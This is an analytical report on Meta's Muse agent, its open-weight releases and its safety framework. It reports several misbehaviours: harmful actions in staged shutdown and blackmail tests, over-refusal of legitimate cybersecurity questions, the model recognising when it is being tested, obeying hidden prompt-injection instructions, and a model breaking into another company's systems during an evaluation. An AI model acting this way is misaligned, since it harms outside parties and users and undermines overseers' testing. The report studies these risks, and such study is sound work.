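Zuckerberg told investors in October that the Muse agent was "the product form" of personal superintelligence. Meta launched it in the United States for people aged 18 and over (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*) and had extended it to Canada by October.

People message the agent in its own app or in WhatsApp. Each agent has its own virtual computer with a browser, so it can fill in forms, book travel, negotiate a lower bill, and keep working after its user closes the app. It remembers what people tell it and makes suggestions unprompted. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives the example of the agent turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. The agent asks before it sends an email or buys something. Most people use it for free, and TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book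 Travel, and Shop* lists paid plans at $20 and $100 a month.

More than 10 million people had set up an agent by 21 October, six weeks after the launch. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, notes that this agrees with an estimate from the market research firm Sensor Tower. Zuckerberg said about 25% of them, or roughly 2.5 million people, used it on any given day. A few weeks after launch, more than 3 million people were giving it at least one instruction a week, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. This is a fast start for a new app, though 3.64 billion people use Meta's other apps every day.

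Shopping is the most common use, with more than a quarter of users shopping through the agent and spending over $200 per purchase on average. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on these transactions, and Zuckerberg expects Muse eventually to earn more per user than the several hundred dollars a year that Meta's existing apps earn from the same people. The fee would give Meta a reason to steer people towards businesses that pay it, even though the agent is supposed to work towards its user's goals.

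The agent provides much of the "personal" part of Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence". It knows its user, works on their behalf and is free for most people. It is not superintelligence, and Meta calls it only "a first step". Like Zuckerberg's 2025 memo, the launch announcement describes little that a human assistant couldn't do. Meta scores models on an internal "Personal Superintelligence Index", a similarly modest measure based on personal and office tasks. The small Muse Ember model beats both Haiku and Luna on this index.

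Access is also less equal than the slogan suggests. The agent started on Muse Spark, and Meta said that paying subscribers would get Muse Wonder first. Zuckerberg wants to serve billions of people, but he described the agent as "very compute-intensive to run". To make it profitable, he is counting on new revenue and a more than tenfold improvement in cost efficiency within a year.

### From open to closed and partly back

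In his July 2025 memo, Zuckerberg gave new safety concerns as the reason to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Muse Spark's closed release nine months later looked like the end of the open-release policy Meta had followed with Llama. But Meta said at the launch that it hoped to open-source future versions, and Axios had reported such plans two days earlier, according to FlowVideo's timeline.

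Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, released the same day as Zuckerberg's long essay. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) treated the two as a single push for openness. Glimmer is small enough to run offline on one consumer graphics card. In *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, Raschka considered the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6, a Chinese open model, the fairest comparison, and found that Glimmer could handle only half as much text at once.

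Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model, separate from Muse Spark, that Meta made by distillation. Meta's model card, which arpecious reproduces in *Optime-30B*, lists Muse Spark as the source. Publishing Glimmer therefore left Muse Spark closed.

In October, the lab released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). The released version, Muse Spark Open, has had additional safety training. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token.

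Safety explains some of Meta's release decisions. Meta cannot take back weights once people have downloaded them, and the extra training shows that it treated the open release differently. But safety does not explain well which models remain closed. Meta has published a very large model built for coding and long tasks, while Muse Ember, which it calls its smallest, is available only through an API.

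Revenue explains that better, because once Meta publishes a model's weights, cloud companies such as Together AI and Fireworks can sell access to it, and Ember's main selling point is its price. In October, Zuckerberg told investors that training was a large fixed cost, so Meta wanted to sell as much high-margin use of its models as it could. He is setting up an enterprise business under CJ Desai to sell it. Meta had little such business to protect in the Llama years.

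The timing suggests that Meta also wants to keep its lead over anyone who might copy its work. It published Muse Spark 1.2 ten weeks after launching it, by which time it had already released two better models, Muse Spark 1.3 six weeks earlier and Muse Wonder three days earlier. Safety training may account for part of the delay.

Rivalry with China is the most convincing explanation for why Meta published any models at all. Open Source For You's *Meta Open Sources Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that the release framed open weights as vital to American competitiveness and as a protection against regulatory capture, in which powerful companies bend the rules in their own favour. Developers who cannot download a good American model can download Qwen or DeepSeek instead. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) claims the lead only among American models,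 which suggests that Meta had not overtaken the best Chinese ones. Meta seems to publish some models to win over developers and policymakers, while holding back the ones it most wants to sell.

### What "open" leaves out

Meta's strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, are closed, and so is Muse Spark 1.3. Customers cannot inspect the weights or run the models on their own machines, and they depend on Meta to keep the models available.

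The two open models have different licences. Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, alter and sell it, which Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. Two months later, Meta returned to a licence of its own for Muse Spark Open. Meta says the "limited commercial terms" of this Muse Model License let "many developers" use the model for free. Others presumably have to pay or ask permission.

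Outsiders cannot rebuild Muse Spark Open from what Meta announced. Meta released the weights, code that makes the model run faster, and support for further training with PyTorch's tools. The announcement does not include the original training data or the pretraining system that Meta spent nine months rebuilding. Researchers can study and modify the finished model, but they cannot check what data it was trained on or test Meta's efficiency claims.

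Few people could run it at home either. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, and all of them must be in memory even though the model uses only a small part at a time. Meta's desktop version needs two Apple Mac Studios with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Most users will rent the model from a hosting company, but unlike Wonder's customers, they can choose their supplier.

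Meta has not opened the Muse agent. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends Glimmer for personal assistants, so a capable developer could build an agent that runs at home and doesn't depend on Meta. That would partly answer Goertzel's objection that Meta shares access while keeping the power. But the developer would have to supply the memory, the secure computer and the connections to shops and banks, and would start with a much weaker model than the one Meta now gives its subscribers.

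## How does Meta decide that a model is safe to release, and what have tests and incidents shown?

Meta reviews its most capable models for catastrophic risk before releasing them, whether or not it publishes the weights. The rules are in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company revised on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark. They cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain it. Meta uses other processes for harms that build up gradually.

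The review has four steps:

1. Meta's staff, sometimes with outside experts, write threat scenarios, which are specific routes from a model to a catastrophe. In one, a small group with little skill learns to carry out complex biological work. In another, a model helps criminals break into a network with ordinary defences at much lower cost.
2. Testers try to get the most dangerous performance they can out of the model without its safeguards, and Meta assigns it a risk level.
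3. Engineers add safeguards, and testers attack them in ways that are realistic for the planned release.
4. Meta judges the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, and decides whether to release the model.

| Level before safeguards | Meaning | What Meta must do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | It may release the model |
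| High | Releasing the model could substantially contribute to a scenario | Protect the weights, and release only if tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Further development alone could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot prevent it | Restrict access to the weights further, and continue development only if the risk is acceptable |

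"Substantially contribute" means only that the model is a material factor in the outcome, which leaves a lot to judgement. The cybersecurity rules are more exact. A model stays at "moderate or lower" if it solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. Otherwise, Meta rates it "high" pending harder tests, such as getting through a corporate network without setting off an alarm.

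The chief AI officer, Wang, makes the decisions with a director of alignment and risk who reports to him. Wang therefore judges the safety of models that his own team trained and that Meta spent heavily to build. Another internal team periodically reviews how the process works.

The first version of the rules, the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, did not cover loss of control. Its instructions were "Stop" at the critical level and "Do not release" at the high level, which Meta later changed to "Develop with mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". The change at the high level is smaller than the wording suggests, because the old rules also allowed a release once safeguards had reduced the risk. In the same revision, Meta lowered the threshold for high risk from a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario to one that would contribute substantially to it. More models should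 therefore reach the high level, but Meta can release them if it trusts its safeguards.

### How Muse Spark passed

Muse Spark was the first test of the new rules. Meta released it on 8 April with a post introducing the framework, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, but published the full evidence 20 days later in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. People were therefore using the model before outsiders could examine the detailed case for releasing it.

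Chemistry and biology were the main concern. Without safeguards, Muse Spark substantially outperformed human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. It also showed some ability to help people acquire, produce or release harmful agents. Meta rated the model "high" because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack.

Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems that block them, deter persistent misuse and look for suspicious patterns in a user's activity over time. It withheld some details to avoid helping attackers. Meta rated the remaining risk with these safeguards as "moderate or lower" and released the model. It gave the same rating to cybersecurity and loss of control, mainly because Muse Spark was not capable enough to carry out the threat scenarios.

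The table gives four of the results, in per cent. A high score is good on BioTIER and bad on the others.

| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | Refusals or safe answers to questions that could help someone develop biological weapons | 98.0 | 75.4 | 95.4 | 59.2 |
| AgentHarm | Compliance with harmful tasks that take an agent several steps | 26.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
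| Agentic Misalignment | Harmful actions in staged situations, such as when an agent faces being shut down | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |
| AgentDojo | Success of instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads | 11.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

The BioTIER result is strong, and far above the 80% that Meta gives as an example of an acceptable score. But the comparison with rivals slightly favors Muse Spark, because Meta tested its complete product, with all its filters, while it tested rivals' models through their APIs, which may lack some of the protections in their apps. For deliberate attacks, Meta's example requires safe answers to only 40% of the questions across a typical set of attacks, so a model could pass even if attackers got dangerous answers to more than half of them.

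The scores for agents are worse. Meta's example limit for Agentic Misalignment is 50%, and Muse Spark passed by only 2.3 points on a test where two of its three rivals did nothing harmful. A limit that lenient does little to separate safe models from unsafe ones. Meta said the results were a baseline for future products, because the Meta AI app did not yet give the model the kind of tools used in these tests. That argument was reasonable in April, but it stopped applying when Meta opened the model to developers and launched an agent.

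The safeguards also blocked harmless requests. Muse Spark by itself refused 11% of legitimate cybersecurity questions, while the default version of Meta AI refused 30%. Zuckerberg's complaint that other labs' models refuse too much therefore also applies to Meta AI.

### A model that knew it was being tested

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Meta relies on tests to decide whether to release a model, and those tests could overstate the model's safety if it behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched.

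In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark's output described the task as a possible test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, but in only 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal ones. Meta then found evidence that this awareness changed the model's behaviour in 3 of the 20 evaluations it checked. None of the three measured dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to launch. Most were external tests whose materials were public, so the model may have recognised them.

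Muse Spark almost never mentioned being tested during the chemistry, biology and hacking evaluations, which makes those results fairly reassuring. It was also poor at pursuing a hidden goal alongside its main task, which a model would need to do to deceive its testers consistently. But Meta was counting what the model said, and a model can recognise a test without saying so. Meta accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make a whole set of evaluations look credible, and that tests of behaviour alone cannot rule this out.

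The results on the model's general conduct are harder to interpret. A model that recognises that a blackmail or shutdown scenario is staged may behave better because it is being tested, or worse because it treats the scenario as fiction. So 47.7% could underestimate or overestimate what Muse Spark would do in a real office.

### Later models

Meta published the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) on 9 July, the day it launched the model. The new version was much better at hacking. Its score on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, rose from 65.4% to 92.9%, and Meta could no longer rule out a "high" risk rating in cybersecurity before safeguards. The ratings stayed at "high" for chemistry and biology and "moderate or lower" for loss of control. Meta again concluded that the risk remaining after safeguards was "moderate or lower" in all three areas.

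The agent scores improved, with the Agentic Misalignment rate falling from 47.7% to 1.1% and hidden instructions on AgentDojo now succeeding 0.7% of the time. Compliance on AgentHarm was 3.4%, but Meta used a checked subset of the tasks, so the result is not directly comparable with April's 26.0%.

A change this large in three months probably reflects real safety training. It is still hard to say how far the improvement extends beyond the tests, because Agentic Misalignment is public and the earlier model often recognised public tests. Muse Spark 1.1 also scored 55.1% on a test of situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances), up from 29.3%. Good results on the tests that Meta withholds from its training teams would be better evidence than another low score on a well-known benchmark.

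Muse Spark's Contemplating mode stayed at the same risk levels as the ordinary model, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*.

Meta released Muse Wonder, the most capable model in the family, in October with less evidence about its safety. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a familiar finding from its model card, a summary document: Meta could not rule out "high" chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" with them. Meta called Wonder its "most aligned model to date" and promised a full report with more safety evaluations "soon". Meta's own rules require it to publish such reports "in a timely manner", which sets no deadline.

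### The Irregular incident

In August 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems. Irregular, a firm that evaluates the security risks of AI models, was testing it and had mistakenly left it with internet access.

The break-in is surprising given the model's low scores on the hardest hacking tests. In July, it had succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on CyScenarioBench, which simulates complex attacks, and 0.8% on ExploitGym, compared with 26.0% and 14.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company may have been an easier target than the simulated ones, or the tests may have understated the model's abilities. Either is a concern, because many real organisations have weak defences.

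The incident shows that one mistake in setting up a test of a dangerous capability can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. It doesn't directly disprove Meta's "moderate or lower" rating, which applies to the model in normal use with its safeguards in place. Evaluators often remove those safeguards to see what a model can do.

The incident also exposed a gap in the framework, which has no threshold for a model that gets past the boundaries of its environment. The loss-of-control rules cover a lab's ability to evaluate a model before release and monitor it afterwards, but Meta lists containment only as an emerging subject that needs more research. Irregular had left the boundary open in this case, so the model did not have to defeat it, but a containment rule could also set standards for how evaluators isolate the models they test. The framework does commit Meta to updating a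 model's safety report promptly if a major incident changes its assessment of the risk.

### Does the safety case work for open weights?

Many of the safeguards that Meta relied on for Muse Spark run on Meta's own computers. Meta can filter requests, watch for suspicious users and block them, but it cannot do any of this once someone has downloaded a model. The only safeguard included with the weights is the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

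That tendency may be strong at first. Muse Spark 1.1 gave safe responses to 97.7% of the BioTIER questions, apparently without Meta's outer filters. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. Meta knows this, since its framework lists making a model "refusal-free" as a normal technique for its own testers. The April safety report included no tests of malicious retraining, on the assumption that users could not get the weights, so its conclusion cannot justify an open release.

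The framework has stricter rules for models whose weights are released publicly. Meta must assume that attackers can retrain the model, and its testers must train it further in dangerous subjects to estimate how capable it could become. For Muse Spark Open, Meta said it had added safety training, found "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", and confirmed that the model met its thresholds. It put detailed results in a model card and promised that a full evaluation report would follow "soon", though the weights were already public.

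The announcement does not explain how those safeguards would withstand retraining. This is crucial because Muse Spark Open comes from version 1.2, which probably contains at least as much knowledge about biology and hacking as version 1.1. To establish that an open model poses only moderate risk, Meta would need to show that retraining is difficult, that the model lacks the most dangerous knowledge, or that attackers would gain little from it.

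There is some evidence for the last of these. In April, Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on practical obstacles to carrying out an attack. One of the open models scored 56.3% on biological threats, against Muse Spark's 50.0%, and both scored 92.0% on operational tasks. Muse Spark scored higher on chemical threats, 66.7% to 53.3%. Attackers could therefore already download a model with broadly similar abilities. But Meta's framework compares a model's risk with what people could do without general-purpose AI, so the existence of another dangerous model doesn't justify a release. This is the right standard, since otherwise every lab could justify releasing a dangerous model by pointing to the one released before it.

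Meta has kept its best model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Wang cited security and performance as the reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). Meta also has commercial reasons to keep the model closed, but the security reason is credible because Meta can correct or withdraw a closed model after release.

### Securing the Muse agent

Prompt injection became a practical risk with the Muse agent, which reads web pages and emails where an attacker can hide instructions. The AgentDojo benchmark measures how vulnerable agents are to these attacks. Meta delayed the agent for months to work on its security.

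The agent's two main protections are its requests for approval and its virtual machine, a walled-off computer that holds the agent and its user's data, as Ortutay reported. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a long technical account published at launch, is meant to help people judge how far to trust the agent.

The virtual machine should stop a hijacked agent from reaching other people's data. It protects the agent's own user less, because that user's data is on the same machine. Requiring the user's approval helps protect that data if the user reads each request carefully and the agent asks before every action that could leak information.

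Even a low failure rate matters when millions of people use the agent. If a model obeys 0.7% of hidden instructions, as Muse Spark 1.1 did on AgentDojo, an agent that faced 100 independent attacks would have about a 50% chance of obeying at least one. Both figures are for the model alone, and Meta's other defences should lower them.

A model can also leak private information when no one is attacking it. Meta's April report included a test of whether a model reveals personal information in the wrong setting, such as by mentioning a medical detail while arranging something unrelated. Over repeated attempts, Muse Spark disclosed 78.3% of the personal details in at least one inappropriate context. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly worse at 82.9%, but GPT-5.4 disclosed only 5.1%. Meta has since trained Muse Wonder not to share private information without permission.

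Less than three weeks after the agent's launch, an outside researcher reported a security flaw that put users' sensitive data at risk. In response, Meta strengthened its protections and added clearer warnings, according to The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026). Warnings are useful, but they rely partly on users to recognize dangerous requests, and many will not be able to.

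### Who can hold Meta to its rules?

In his August essay, Zuckerberg offered one check on the company's managers: Meta's board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. The April framework had given the board only general oversight of products and compliance. By October, Meta was calling its rules the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, but it did not mention any board decision when it released Muse Spark Open. The board's power is limited because it covers the criteria rather than each model, and because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who disagree with him.

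European law is a more independent check. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta must still obey the Act, and publishing weights would not free its strongest models from the main duties. Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models.

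California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report on catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, protect whistleblowers, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Some of Meta's promises closely match these duties, including its promise to give the authorities summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Breaking such a promise could have legal consequences.

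But the law is limited. It defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used in training, which Meta has not disclosed for Muse Spark. Most of the critical incidents it covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in like the one in August might not count. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Meta takes in about $700 million a day.

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Aguirre heads, gave Meta a D in its December 2025 AI Safety Index, and gave Anthropic and OpenAI each a C+. Meta's grade predates the revised framework and all the Muse safety reports, so it reflects practices Meta has since tried to improve.
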